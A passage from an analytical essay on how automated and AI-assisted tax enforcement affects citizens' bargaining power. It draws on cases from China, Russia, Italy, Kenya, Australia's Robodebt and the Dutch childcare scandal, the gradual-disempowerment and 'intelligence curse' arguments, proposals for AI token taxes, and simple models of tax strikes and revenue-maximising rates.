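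Homes make up almost two thirds of household wealth in Chinese cities, yet homeowners there pay no annual property tax outside trials in Shanghai and Chongqing. The government began a national register of homeowners in 2015. In 2021 Xi Jinping, the most powerful Chinese leader in decades, tried to extend the tax to fifteen large cities and failed. Lü and Zhang attribute this to a lack of political will rather than difficulty administering the tax.

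Houses are hard to hide and their owners cannot vote the party out, so the most likely reason for the party's caution about taxing homes is fear of unrest. This counts against the idea that good enforcement frees a government from public opinion. Homeowners can deter the party from imposing a tax, but they still cannot make it explain how it spends its money. To make up for the taxes the party avoided, local governments took farmland and leased it to developers, and land disputes became a leading cause of unrest.

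Technology has also made China's income tax easier to notice. Most workers used to pay it only through deductions from their wages. In 2018 the tax office launched a phone app for claiming allowances, and city residents now search online for information about the tax every spring.

Tax evasion is so common among business owners that local officials can threaten almost any of them with punishment, which, in Zhang's account, weakens the owners' bargaining power. Better detection through AI would strengthen this threat if officials could still choose whom to punish, but weaken it if they had to treat every evader alike, because an owner who paid in full would then have little to fear.

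### Russia

Since 2015 Russian businesses have had to send the tax service details of every invoice behind their VAT returns, and software compares each buyer's claim with the seller's record. In 2017 shops began switching to cash registers that transmit every receipt. By 2019 the tax service put uncollected VAT at less than 1 per cent. The European Union's estimate for its members was about 10 per cent, although the two figures measure different things. Mikhail Mishustin, who ran the tax service through these changes, became prime minister in January 2020.

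Russia was also authoritarian before it automated tax enforcement. By 2015, the American organisation Freedom House had rated it "Not Free" for a decade. In 2003 the state arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and a critic of President Vladimir Putin. It then broke up his oil company, Yukos, through enormous tax claims that required only auditors and obedient courts.

On 14 June 2018 the Russian government announced both a rise in VAT from 18 to 20 per cent and a higher pension age. Thousands of people protested against the pension plan, and Putin softened it in August, but the VAT rise went through unchanged. People had good reason to care more about pensions, because the plan cost many workers years of income, while the VAT rise added at most 1.7 per cent to prices. Workers could also see exactly what they were losing under the pension plan.

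In 2024 Putin promised to leave the main taxes alone until 2030. In September 2025 the finance ministry proposed raising VAT to 22 per cent from January 2026, mainly to pay for defence and security. Parliament passed the law, and Putin signed it on 28 November. Small firms won one concession after owners complained. The ministry had wanted to lower the annual sales threshold for VAT from 60 million roubles to 10 million at once, but the law lowered it in steps, to 20 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028.

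Software probably makes it practical to bring so many tiny firms into VAT, but it does much less to explain why the public stayed quiet. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russians have risked prison for protesting, so the government has little need for automated tax enforcement to silence its critics.

### Italian voters reward enforcement

From 2007 Italy's land agency laid aerial photographs over its digital property maps and found more than two million plots with buildings missing from the register. *Ghost-House Busters* (Casaburi and Troiano, 2016) found that mayors' re-election rates were 4.8 per cent higher where this "Ghost Buildings" programme was more intense by one standard deviation, a typical difference between towns. If 40 in every 100 mayors would otherwise have won, about 42 did.

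People who had registered their buildings gained from the programme, and local governments spent more. Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance would predict this, since people who pay willingly want the state to catch those who don't. It is also the best evidence that automated enforcement can remain subject to elections, because Italian mayors needed votes as much after the programme as before.

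An uncomfortable implication of this result is that a politician can gain votes by enforcing taxes against a minority if most voters are honest, or think they are. In Italy the minority really had failed to register their buildings. The study covers only a one-off search for buildings, and voters might feel differently about permanent monitoring of their bank accounts.

### Kenya and Indonesia

Kenya's tax authority requires businesses to issue electronic invoices, and since 2024 businesses have generally been unable to deduct expenses without them. That year's finance bill would have raised about $2.7 billion through new taxes, including VAT on bread. As first published, it would also have exempted the tax authority from part of the data protection law. Young Kenyans organised against the bill online, and a developer built a chatbot, Finance Bill GPT, to explain it. On 25 June 2024 protesters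 broke into parliament. President William Ruto abandoned the bill the next day and dismissed nearly all his ministers two weeks later. The state's human rights commission counted 39 deaths in the protests by early July.

In 2025 the elected head of Pati, a district on the Indonesian island of Java, raised property tax by up to 250 per cent. He cancelled the increase after an outcry, but tens of thousands of people still gathered on 13 August to demand his resignation. The district council opened an inquiry that could have led to his removal, and in October it voted to keep him.

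Neither protest depended on people's ability to hide anything from the tax office. A farmer in Pati cannot hide a field, and a Kenyan buying bread pays VAT in the price. The protesters forced the governments to retreat by making the taxes politically dangerous, and better detection would not have prevented that. But Kenya brought back several of the bill's measures in December 2024, in a separate law that caused much less outcry.

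Neither case tests automation directly, because people objected to higher taxes rather than to how the government collected them. Both countries also had elections and a press that could report what happened.

### When the system is wrong

The two best-known failures of automated enforcement concerned welfare payments, but they are relevant to tax enforcement because one used tax records and the other took place inside a tax office. Both also show how long a democracy can take to correct an automated system.

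Australia pays some benefits fortnightly, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures for the whole year. In 2015 the government began testing a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that compared the fortnightly earnings with the annual figures. It ran the scheme nationally from 2016. When the figures did not match, the software often divided the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights.

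Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then works for 13 fortnights at $1,000 each. The student reports everything correctly. The software divides $13,000 by 26 and calculates a debt as if the student had earned $500 in every fortnight, including the ones on benefits. To disprove the debt, the student has to find payslips that may be years old.

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then stopped payments and demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many victims were targeted in fraud investigations that officials had started without the model, so the software was only part of the failure.

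| | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| Early official finding against the practice | A tribunal, March 2017 | The national ombudsman, August 2017 |
| Turning point | Government conceded in court, November 2019 | Highest administrative court dropped its strict reading of the law, October 2019 |
| Who forced the change | Legal aid lawyers and two women who sued | Parents and their lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament |
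| Political result | Public inquiry after a change of government in 2022 | Cabinet resigned, January 2021 |

The Australian government demanded at least A$1.7 billion that people did not owe and collected about A$750 million of it. It refunded the money, paid compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more, so the scheme lost money although it was meant to save it.

In both countries the first rulings helped few people besides those who had complained. The Australian tribunal cancelled individual debts, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method and the government kept sending the letters for more than two years. Elections were also slow to help. Australians re-elected the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was running. In the Netherlands, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet, won the election two months later and stayed in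 office until 2024.

This is a more troubling version of the Italian result. Most voters received no payment demands, and many probably approved of a government that pursued welfare cheats. Lawyers, reporters and parliamentary committees did most to hold the two governments to account, and none of them got their power from the victims' tax payments.

Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025), in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration*, explain why more accurate software would not remove the problem. The designers of a machine-learning system must choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more cheats but also accuses more innocent people. A false alarm in a cancer test leads to a second test, but a state that acts on a false alarm may take someone's money first and leave that person to prove the mistake.

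### Losing a sense of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to this kind of system before anything goes wrong for them. They asked 1,198 people in Britain to read short descriptions of how a country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials and others about an AI system that was fast and cheap. The rest read about the same AI system with one of three drawbacks added. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions. These are the results for tax:

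| Description of the tax office | Loss of control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials check returns | 3.98 | 3.31 |
| AI checks returns quickly and cheaply | 4.33 | 3.72 |
| The same, but with so many auditors gone that nobody can correct the AI | 5.48 | 2.76 |
| The same, but officials approve its decisions unread and AI handles the first appeal | 5.42 | 2.74 |
| The same, but nobody knows how it decides | 5.48 | 2.66 |

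People who read only good things about the AI trusted the government more but felt less in control. The difference in perceived control is small, about a third of a point, but it fits the worry behind the collection argument. People may be content with an efficient tax office while feeling they have less influence over it.

The much larger effects in the last three rows are harder to interpret. The descriptions in those rows included layoffs, unfair treatment and secrecy, while the description of human officials mentioned only tedium, occasional mistakes and slow refunds. A story about corrupt or vindictive human auditors might have upset people just as much. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and Wuttke and colleagues did not measure whether people who felt less in control would make the government more accountable by protesting or voting differently, or would give up.

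### Officials who refuse

The US Treasury has announced a plan that resembles the description of a tax office that has lost its auditors. Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS from 2023 to 2025, writes in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* (2026) that the Treasury secretary expects better technology and AI to let the agency manage with fewer staff. Besides processing returns, those staff can object to an order, as some did in 2025.

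American law forbids the IRS to disclose tax records except for purposes that Congress has listed. In early 2025, immigration authorities asked for the addresses of about 700,000 people they believed to be in the country illegally, and the IRS refused. Its acting head, Doug O'Donnell, retired in February. On 7 April the government signed an agreement to share the data, and O'Donnell's successor, Melanie Krause, and the chief privacy officer left soon afterwards. In June the agency's acting chief lawyer refused a request for 7.3 million people's addresses and lost the post two days later, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

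Thousands of IRS employees were taking buyouts in the same months, so not every departure was a protest. The refusals also did not stop the policy. In August immigration authorities submitted 1.28 million names, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses. It could not match most of the other names to its records, but better software might well solve that problem. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked further sharing after finding that the IRS had broken the law.

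The government also had a financial reason not to share the data. Immigrants without legal status file tax returns partly because they have trusted the IRS to keep their details private. The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, estimated that sharing the data could cost the government roughly $300 billion in lost tax over ten years. The administration went ahead anyway. These taxpayers could not vote, and the state's continued need for their cooperation gave them very little protection.

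Officials who object to an order can still slow it down and tell outsiders, which is often how judges and reporters learn of it. The chance of this depends on how many people the order needs. Kleven and colleagues' model of large firms, in which any employee may expose a fraud, also applies to governments. Suppose that each official who handles an unlawful order has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 100 officials, 18 per cent with ten and 6 per cent with three. The numbers are invented, and frightened officials may all keep quiet together, but involving fewer officials makes exposure less likely. An AI system that does the work of 97 of the 100 officials removes most of the risk of exposure, even if it never makes a mistake and three people still sign every decision.

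Software could keep a record of every order, which would be a partial substitute if a court or an inspector could read it. Werfel doubts that a later government could easily reverse a large expansion of AI, because the systems spread through an agency's work and become hard to remove. He also notes that in 2024 Republican members of Congress complained about the IRS using AI to monitor Americans' bank accounts, and that by 2026 most questions about government AI came from Democrats.

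## The 2025 warning that AI profits will replace taxes on people

The tax offices described so far collect money that people earn or spend. In 2025 two groups of writers warned of a future in which AI does most of the work, people earn little, and governments rely on taxes from AI profits. This revenue-source argument would hold even if tax offices never bought new software.

### A government that needs little from its people

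Kulveit and colleagues made the argument in January 2025. They say citizens influence a government visibly, by voting and campaigning, and also because it needs them. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people underrate it because no state has ever been able to do without its population.

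AI could take over much of what states need people for. If AI does most of the work, it will produce most of the tax revenue, and the government will gain less from educating people. AI surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, who can now refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI could also replace officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt AI to save money and for fear of falling behind other countries.

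Kulveit and colleagues cite Levi's 1988 book for the point that tax collection rests on widespread voluntary compliance. But their account of how AI would change taxation covers only where the revenue comes from. They do not consider a state that still taxes wages but uses AI to collect the money without taxpayers' cooperation, so their paper gives the collection argument little direct support.

Governments now depend on what their citizens earn. If wages disappear, a government could tax AI and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think citizens would then depend on those payments, which would give the government economic power over them. Dutch parents experienced some of this dependence when officials stopped their childcare benefits, even though most of them presumably had other income.

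Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, disputes part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that governments could lose their incentive to look after most citizens once those citizens' work had no value, but doubts that everyone would lose out, because people would still own the AI companies and run the government. If AI systems did what their developers intended, these people would have excellent advice and strong reasons to protect their position. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

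This is an important objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it does little to ease concerns about accountability, because a country run by a few dozen owners and officials whom nobody can remove is already unaccountable.

Davidson also suggests that the government use AI taxes to give everyone a single grant, so that people don't depend on yearly payments. The law would require them to invest the grant and spend only the returns. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on the state, so people would still be relying on its goodwill. Davidson answered that this is equally true today. The grant does seem safer than an annual payment, because a government can cut a payment just by changing its budget, but to seize investments it has to break rules that also protect the rich.

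### How much AI resembles oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, in April 2025. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people either make them money or can threaten their power. AI, like oil, takes enormous capital to produce, and a few organisations control it. Governments and companies that earned their income from AI would get no return from schools or salaries, so they would stop paying for them.

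Drago and Laine also propose a way to tell whether this is happening. They say the curse will have taken hold when ordinary countries' revenue looks more like that of the oil states. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The test is rough, since company taxes also rise when ordinary businesses do well, but it could show that the theory is wrong.

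But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries in *From Rents to Welfare*, think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

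Drago and Laine reply that AI would let rulers detect and defeat revolts, so this protection would fail. They may be right, but the danger would then come from AI policing, and would exist even in a state that still relied on income tax.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and had competent officials, working courts and an inquisitive press. One reader of the essays rejected the standard story of the curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

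This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but Drago and Laine also cite broader evidence. In 2019 the economists Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Most research on oil likewise suggests that it helps dictators stay in power more than it undermines democracies.

Norway is far from a full test of the AI warning, because around 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and serve in its army. Its experience shows that a democracy can survive a windfall while it needs its people, but no democracy has yet existed without needing them.

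Oil also differs from AI in where it comes from. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that foreign oil companies had to deal with the governments whose territory held the oil, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing a resource that any country can develop. Oil states could seize the industry in the 1970s because companies could not move the wells, but most governments today have no leading AI company to seize.

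### What automation does to the tax base

In the near term, automation may leave governments short of money, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rates in the European Union at 37 per cent for labour and 19.6 per cent for capital. At those rates, a government loses about €17 in tax when €100 of income moves from workers to owners of capital.

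In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, from about 52 to 47 per cent. Multiplied by the 17.4-point difference in tax rates, that fall reduces revenue by 0.79 per cent of value added, the measure of economic output used here. Slightly more expensive public services add 0.09 per cent to the deficit, which rises by 0.87 per cent in total because the figures are rounded, even though the economy grows by 12 per cent.

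The result depends on whether public services grow with demand and on who owns the new machines and software. The table shows the change in the deficit, excluding interest on debt, as a percentage of value added.

| Owners of the capital that automation adds | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, who pay tax where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
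| Foreigners, who pay tax where they invest | +0.8 | +0.2 |

If residents own the capital and public services stay frozen, growth improves the budget. If foreigners own it and pay tax in their own countries, the deficit rises much more, whatever the government does about services. This is a realistic worry for Europe because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, holding that growth enlarges the tax base and lets governments collect more without raising rates. Both views can be true. In Bastani and colleagues' model, wage tax receipts rise by 2.8 per cent while the economy grows by 12 per cent, so the government has more money but still falls short of what voters expect.

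These scenarios are far from a rentier state. At the model's tax rates, taxes on wages fall from about 43 per cent of the revenue it covers to 40 per cent. Taxes on wages and spending together still supply about three quarters afterwards. But the model assumes that everyone keeps a job, and it covers a much smaller change than the one Drago and Laine describe, in which AI can do almost any job better than a person.

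A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood covers the extreme case. It gives the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

*s* ÷ (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a number chosen for illustration, the limit is 41 per cent of national income when labour's share is 52 per cent, and 26 per cent when the share is 30 per cent. When the share is 10 per cent, the limit is less than 10 per cent of national income, and reaching it would require a 95 per cent tax on wages. Many rich countries collect more than a third of national income in tax, so they would have to raise much of their revenue from other sources long before wages vanished.

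The cost of supporting people who lose their jobs further weakens government finances. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated ten years in an average OECD country under six sets of assumptions. Total tax revenue stayed roughly level in the best case and fell by 15 per cent in the worst. After subtracting modest spending on displaced workers, the worst case was a fall of 28 per cent. They offer these figures as illustrations of the risk, not predictions of its severity.

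So the early stages of automation would be quite unlike the oil boom of the 1970s, when new revenue let rulers stop asking citizens for money. A government whose revenue lags behind the economy has to ask voters to accept higher taxes or reduced services. If the bargaining account is right, this gives citizens more influence for a while. It also gives governments a strong reason to find new revenue, and AI companies are the obvious source.

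### Bargaining with a few companies

A government that got much of its revenue from AI companies would still have to bargain with those companies. Suppose it raises $1 trillion a year, with ten AI companies paying $40 billion each and 20 million workers paying $30,000 each. If one company moves its profits abroad, the government loses 4 per cent of its revenue. About 1.3 million workers would have to leave together to cause the same loss.

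Companies can also move profits more easily than workers can move. In Bates and Lien's model, the taxpayers whose wealth is easiest to move win the largest concessions, and here those taxpayers would be the companies. They might ask for cheap electricity, light regulation or protection from competitors, but would have little reason to ask for better schools, especially if they no longer hired many people.

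AI companies might even win formal rights. Kuwait's merchants, who also paid for their government, got a legislative council in 1938. A council of AI companies whose approval was needed for new taxes would count as representation in the sense used here, but most citizens would have no way to remove anyone from office.

Governments would also have some power over the companies. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and governments can take shares in the companies, as oil states did. This power would belong mainly to the countries where the companies and their equipment are based. The United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies.

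### Token taxes and public shares

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. Sceptics consider taxes on robots and automation hard to define and administer, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the research. A tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, avoids some of that difficulty because AI companies already charge by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a proposal in the US Congress to spend the revenue on work such as building homes and caring for children and the elderly.

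*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) sets out how a tax on sales of AI tokens could work. At a 10 per cent rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents for each dollar it charged for tokens. The tax would apply where the customer lives, so a country with no AI industry would still receive money. Companies could under-report their tokens, so the cloud provider running the model would count them independently. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings.

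The independent count and the standard rates are still unsolved research problems. A business could also avoid the tax altogether by running a free model on its own computers. The government would depend on honest records from AI companies and cloud providers, much as it now depends on employers to withhold tax from wages. With token taxes, it would therefore need the cooperation of a handful of firms instead of millions of people.

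Irwin and colleagues would also exempt tokens that businesses use to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment. This is standard practice for consumption taxes, but it weakens the case for a token tax as a substitute for taxes on labour. The tax would apply to a student's use of a chatbot for homework but not to a firm's use of AI to replace its accountants.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues for a broader consumption tax to fund a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. This would reduce inequality even if almost all income came from capital, but it would do little to restore citizens' bargaining power. If a government pays someone $1,000 a month and takes back $200 when they spend it, it has in effect paid them $800. People might still resent the tax, and the experiments in Uganda suggest that resentment makes them more demanding,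 but they could not pressure the government by withholding money that came from it.

Public ownership would bring in money without taxing people. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time transfer to a national fund. The fund would pay dividends to the public and help finance housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

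A fund of this kind would give the American government, much like an oil state's, a large income that did not depend on its citizens' work. People who received dividends might come to see the money as theirs and watch closely how politicians managed it. Their position would be even stronger if they held the shares in their own names, as under Davidson's grants, because a future government could not then stop the payments simply by changing how the fund spent its income.

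## How much bargaining power automated enforcement takes from taxpayers

The collection argument is about today's governments, which depend on taxing their citizens' earnings, unlike a government that could live mostly on dividends from AI companies. Under automated enforcement, people would keep working and paying, but they could no longer make the tax hard to collect.

The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume a would-be dictator. Ministers have had a practical reason to keep taxpayers on their side, because resentful people hide more income and refuse to pay more often. Once software can find the income and a bank can hand over the tax, goodwill brings in less money, so ministers who must choose between taxpayers and somebody else will side with taxpayers a little less often. No parliament votes on this change, because it results from improvements to the tax office that most honest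 people welcome. A later government that wants to tax people unfairly will inherit the data and the software, and will need fewer officials who might refuse to help.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, describes a broader version of this worry that also covers surveillance, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Automated tax enforcement already exists, though it seems minor beside these, and a rough calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much bargaining power taxpayers lose to it.

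### What a tax strike could hold back

Suppose that taxpayers across a country refuse to pay. The government still receives whatever employers and banks withhold, and it recovers some of the rest by force, for example by seizing goods. If *w* is the share of revenue that arrives through withholding, and *r* is the share of the remainder that force can recover, the revenue at risk is:

(1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*)

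| Share withheld (*w*) | Share of the rest recoverable by force (*r*) | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 63% |
| 30% | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 60% | 8% |

The share of a government's revenue that taxpayers can hold back has fallen from 63 per cent to 8 per cent. Withholding alone lowers it to 18 per cent. Rich countries adopted withholding in the last century, so better recovery of unpaid tax lowers their share by only another 10 points. In a country where employers withhold little, the same improvement in recovery lowers it by 35 points.

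These figures assume that everybody refuses. If only one taxpayer in four refuses, the loss is about 16 per cent of revenue in the top row and 2 per cent in the bottom row, which a government could cover by borrowing.

The share of unpaid tax that the government can recover by force also depends on how many people refuse to pay. Suppose that courts and bailiffs can deal with 600,000 debtors a year. If a million people refuse, the government recovers from 60 per cent of them, but if six million refuse, it recovers from only 10 per cent, and the revenue at risk rises back to 18 per cent. Large numbers protect people only while each case takes staff time. Ordering a bank to hand over the money takes almost none, so the legal power to collect directly from accounts, which Britain's tax office already has, weakens a tax strike more than any software for finding income.

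Workers could still deny the government tax by stopping work, since employers cannot withhold tax from wages they don't pay. But this costs workers far more than refusing to pay the tax. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, someone who refuses to pay $100 of tax is $100 better off until the government collects it, whereas someone who denies the government $100 by striking loses $300 of take-home pay.

### How high the rate could go

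Taxpayers also restrain a government without organising, by hiding income, moving away or working less. Let *e* be the percentage by which taxable income falls when the share of income people keep falls by 1 per cent. This measures the elasticity of the tax base in a slightly different way from the merchants' and farmers' *e* in the medieval example. If people would declare an income of 100 with no tax, a flat tax at rate *t* raises:

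100 × *t* × (1 − *t*)ᵉ

A slightly higher rate increases the take from each dollar, in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*, and shrinks the number of dollars, in proportion to *e* ÷ (1 − *t*). Revenue peaks where the two are equal:

*t* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*)

With *e* at 0.5, the peak is 67 per cent. If better enforcement cuts *e* to 0.2, it rises to 83 per cent.

Enforcement lowers *e* only by making it riskier to hide income, because people who move away or work less aren't hiding income that an audit could find. In the example, hiding accounts for 0.3 of the original *e* of 0.5, and moving and working less account for the other 0.2. The table shows what happens to an income of 100, ignoring fines and other costs of hiding.

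| | Hiding possible, 67% tax | No hiding, 67% tax | No hiding, 83% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income earned in the country | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.9 |
| Income hidden | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | 38.5 | 53.5 | 58.2 |
| What people keep | 41.8 | 26.8 | 11.6 |

Stopping people from hiding income increases revenue by 15. Raising the tax rate to the new peak adds less than 5 more and costs taxpayers about 15. Only a ruler who gives almost no weight to their welfare would go that far. Even the rich democracies that tax most heavily collect only about half of national income, which is below both peaks, so something other than fear of a shrinking tax base already holds them back.

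A government could also pass the gain on to taxpayers by cutting the rate. If taxpayers can't hide income, a rate of about 43 per cent raises the same 38.5 that the 67 per cent rate raised before. The government could therefore cut the rate to 43 per cent or raise it to 83, and which it chooses depends on who can remove it from power.

The peak would probably rise by less than this, because some people who can no longer hide income will work less or emigrate instead. A builder who did cash jobs on Saturdays may stop working on Saturdays. If a third of the hiding is replaced in this way, *e* falls only to 0.3 and the peak is 77 per cent.

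The loss of bargaining power is also uneven. Employees lose little because they could hide little income to begin with. Builders, landlords and shopkeepers lose the most. People and companies that can move abroad keep their influence, and in Bates and Lien's model the government has most reason to please them.

### A ruler with a share in everyone's income

A state that can tax everyone also gains when anyone prospers. The American economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument for this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything and leaves. A "stationary bandit" takes from the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile and by protecting them from other thieves. Olson's example is China in the 1920s, where warlords taxed their territories heavily. Most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently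 preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson also recalls an Italian villager who preferred monarchy because a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, repairs faulty wiring.

The larger a ruler's share of national income, the more he will spend on public goods such as roads. A ruler who receives a third of national income gets back a third of whatever a new road adds to it, so he keeps building until the last dollar spent adds three dollars. With a share of 67 per cent he continues until it adds $1.50, and with 83 per cent until it adds $1.20. A road that adds $1.30 for each dollar spent would get built only if the tax office were strong enough to collect the 83 per cent share.

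This is a real benefit, but it would have to be very large to make up for the higher rate. In the invented example, people keep 11.6 under the higher rate and 26.8 under the lower one without hiding, so the extra roads and schools would have to more than double the size of the economy before people broke even. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. Encouraging the ruler to look after people does not make the ruler accountable to them, because they still cannot dismiss him.

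Olson thought that a majority of voters would tax less than an autocrat. Suppose that at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat loses a third of that in tax revenue, one dollar, and breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the country's income in wages and profits loses a second dollar, so it stops at a lower rate. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority with a large enough share of earnings takes nothing for itself. On this reasoning, better enforcement is fairly safe in the hands of a broad majority. Olson did not extend this conclusion to small parties and lobbies, which bear hardly any of the loss in national income that their taking causes.

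The argument also fails for rulers who do not expect to stay in power long. Suppose a workshop is worth $100,000 and pays $5,000 a year in tax. A ruler who expects ten more years in power collects $50,000 by taxing it and $100,000 by seizing it. Complete ownership records make seizure easier, and owners have little reason to trust an autocrat's promise not to seize their property, because no court can enforce it.

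Evidence from the former communist countries suggests that politicians look after the people they can tax. Gehlbach's *Representation through Taxation* begins with Pskov, a poor region of north-western Russia whose governor, Evgeny Mikhailov, created a local vodka industry in 1997. The region had no special advantage in making vodka, and no organised group was asking for the industry. But vodka was easy to tax because officials needed to observe only a factory's output, not its profits. In its first year, the region's new vodka monopoly paid about eight billion roubles, slightly more than $1 million, into the regional budget. The existing engineering, food processing and farming sectors got less attention.

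Gehlbach found the same pattern across much of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. Governments there concentrated on taxing large old enterprises rather than small firms, which evaded more, and they favoured the sectors that paid tax. Eastern European governments, which hoped to join the European Union, also learned to tax individuals and new businesses, and organised groups did best there, as they usually do.

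This reverses the bargaining account, in which people who can put their wealth out of reach win concessions. Both can be true, depending on whether the hidden money would come back in return for better treatment. Kuwait's pearl merchants returned when the ruler dropped his taxes, so he had a reason to please them. If market traders will hide income however well the government behaves, a politician gains nothing by helping them. AI that made their income visible might give politicians a reason to repair the market roof.

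Representation as Gehlbach describes it, though, means that politicians favour an industry, and it doesn't give the industry a right to refuse a tax. Being easy to tax also had a disadvantage in Pskov, where the regional government seized a private manufacturer's plant in payment of debts and used it to set up its own vodka producer.

### Taxpayers with AI of their own

AI gives new tools to taxpayers as well as tax offices. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI able to do most intellectual work could make states despotic, but could also leave them too weak to govern if other groups gained the new abilities. Taxpayers can already use today's language models to begin changing the balance of power with tax offices in three areas.

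Tax avoidance, which means legally arranging one's affairs to owe less tax, used to need an expensive adviser. If a scheme saves a shopkeeper $3,000 a year and the adviser charges $5,000, the shopkeeper pays the tax. If an AI adviser charges $100, millions of shopkeepers may use the scheme. Software that detects hidden income can't stop them, because they haven't hidden any. The government has to change the law, which in a democracy moves the dispute from the tax office to a parliament that shopkeepers help elect.

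AI also makes appeals cheaper to write, and each appeal obliges an official to explain a decision, which is accountability on a small scale.

Organising matters most, since it could replace some of the bargaining power that tax strikes used to give taxpayers. Kenyan protesters already had a chatbot that explained the 2024 finance bill. Taxpayers could also pool their audit letters, use AI to work out whom the tax office was choosing to audit, and publish the findings if the office was singling out one region or party.

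A tax office still has the advantage because it has everyone's records, while each taxpayer starts with only their own, and it can compel payment. Most people also use AI that runs on a company's computers, so asking a chatbot about undeclared income may leave a record that investigators can demand.

### Whether a state can see too much

Taxpayers may also cooperate less willingly as the state sees more of what they do. Alston and Carugati argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that legibility strengthens a state only up to a threshold. Beyond it, people censor themselves and withdraw from public life because they know officials may be watching, and the state loses the trust and consent that much of its capacity depends on. If this is right, automated enforcement is self-limiting, because a government that pushes it too far will lose more in cooperation than it gains in information.

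Alston and Carugati do not estimate where the threshold lies, but it seems to be high for income records. Denmark's tax office knows nearly everyone's wages, and Danes still vote for high taxes. Using tax records for other purposes probably does more damage than collecting them. The American government shared taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities despite the risk to its revenue, so a threshold can exist without restraining the government.

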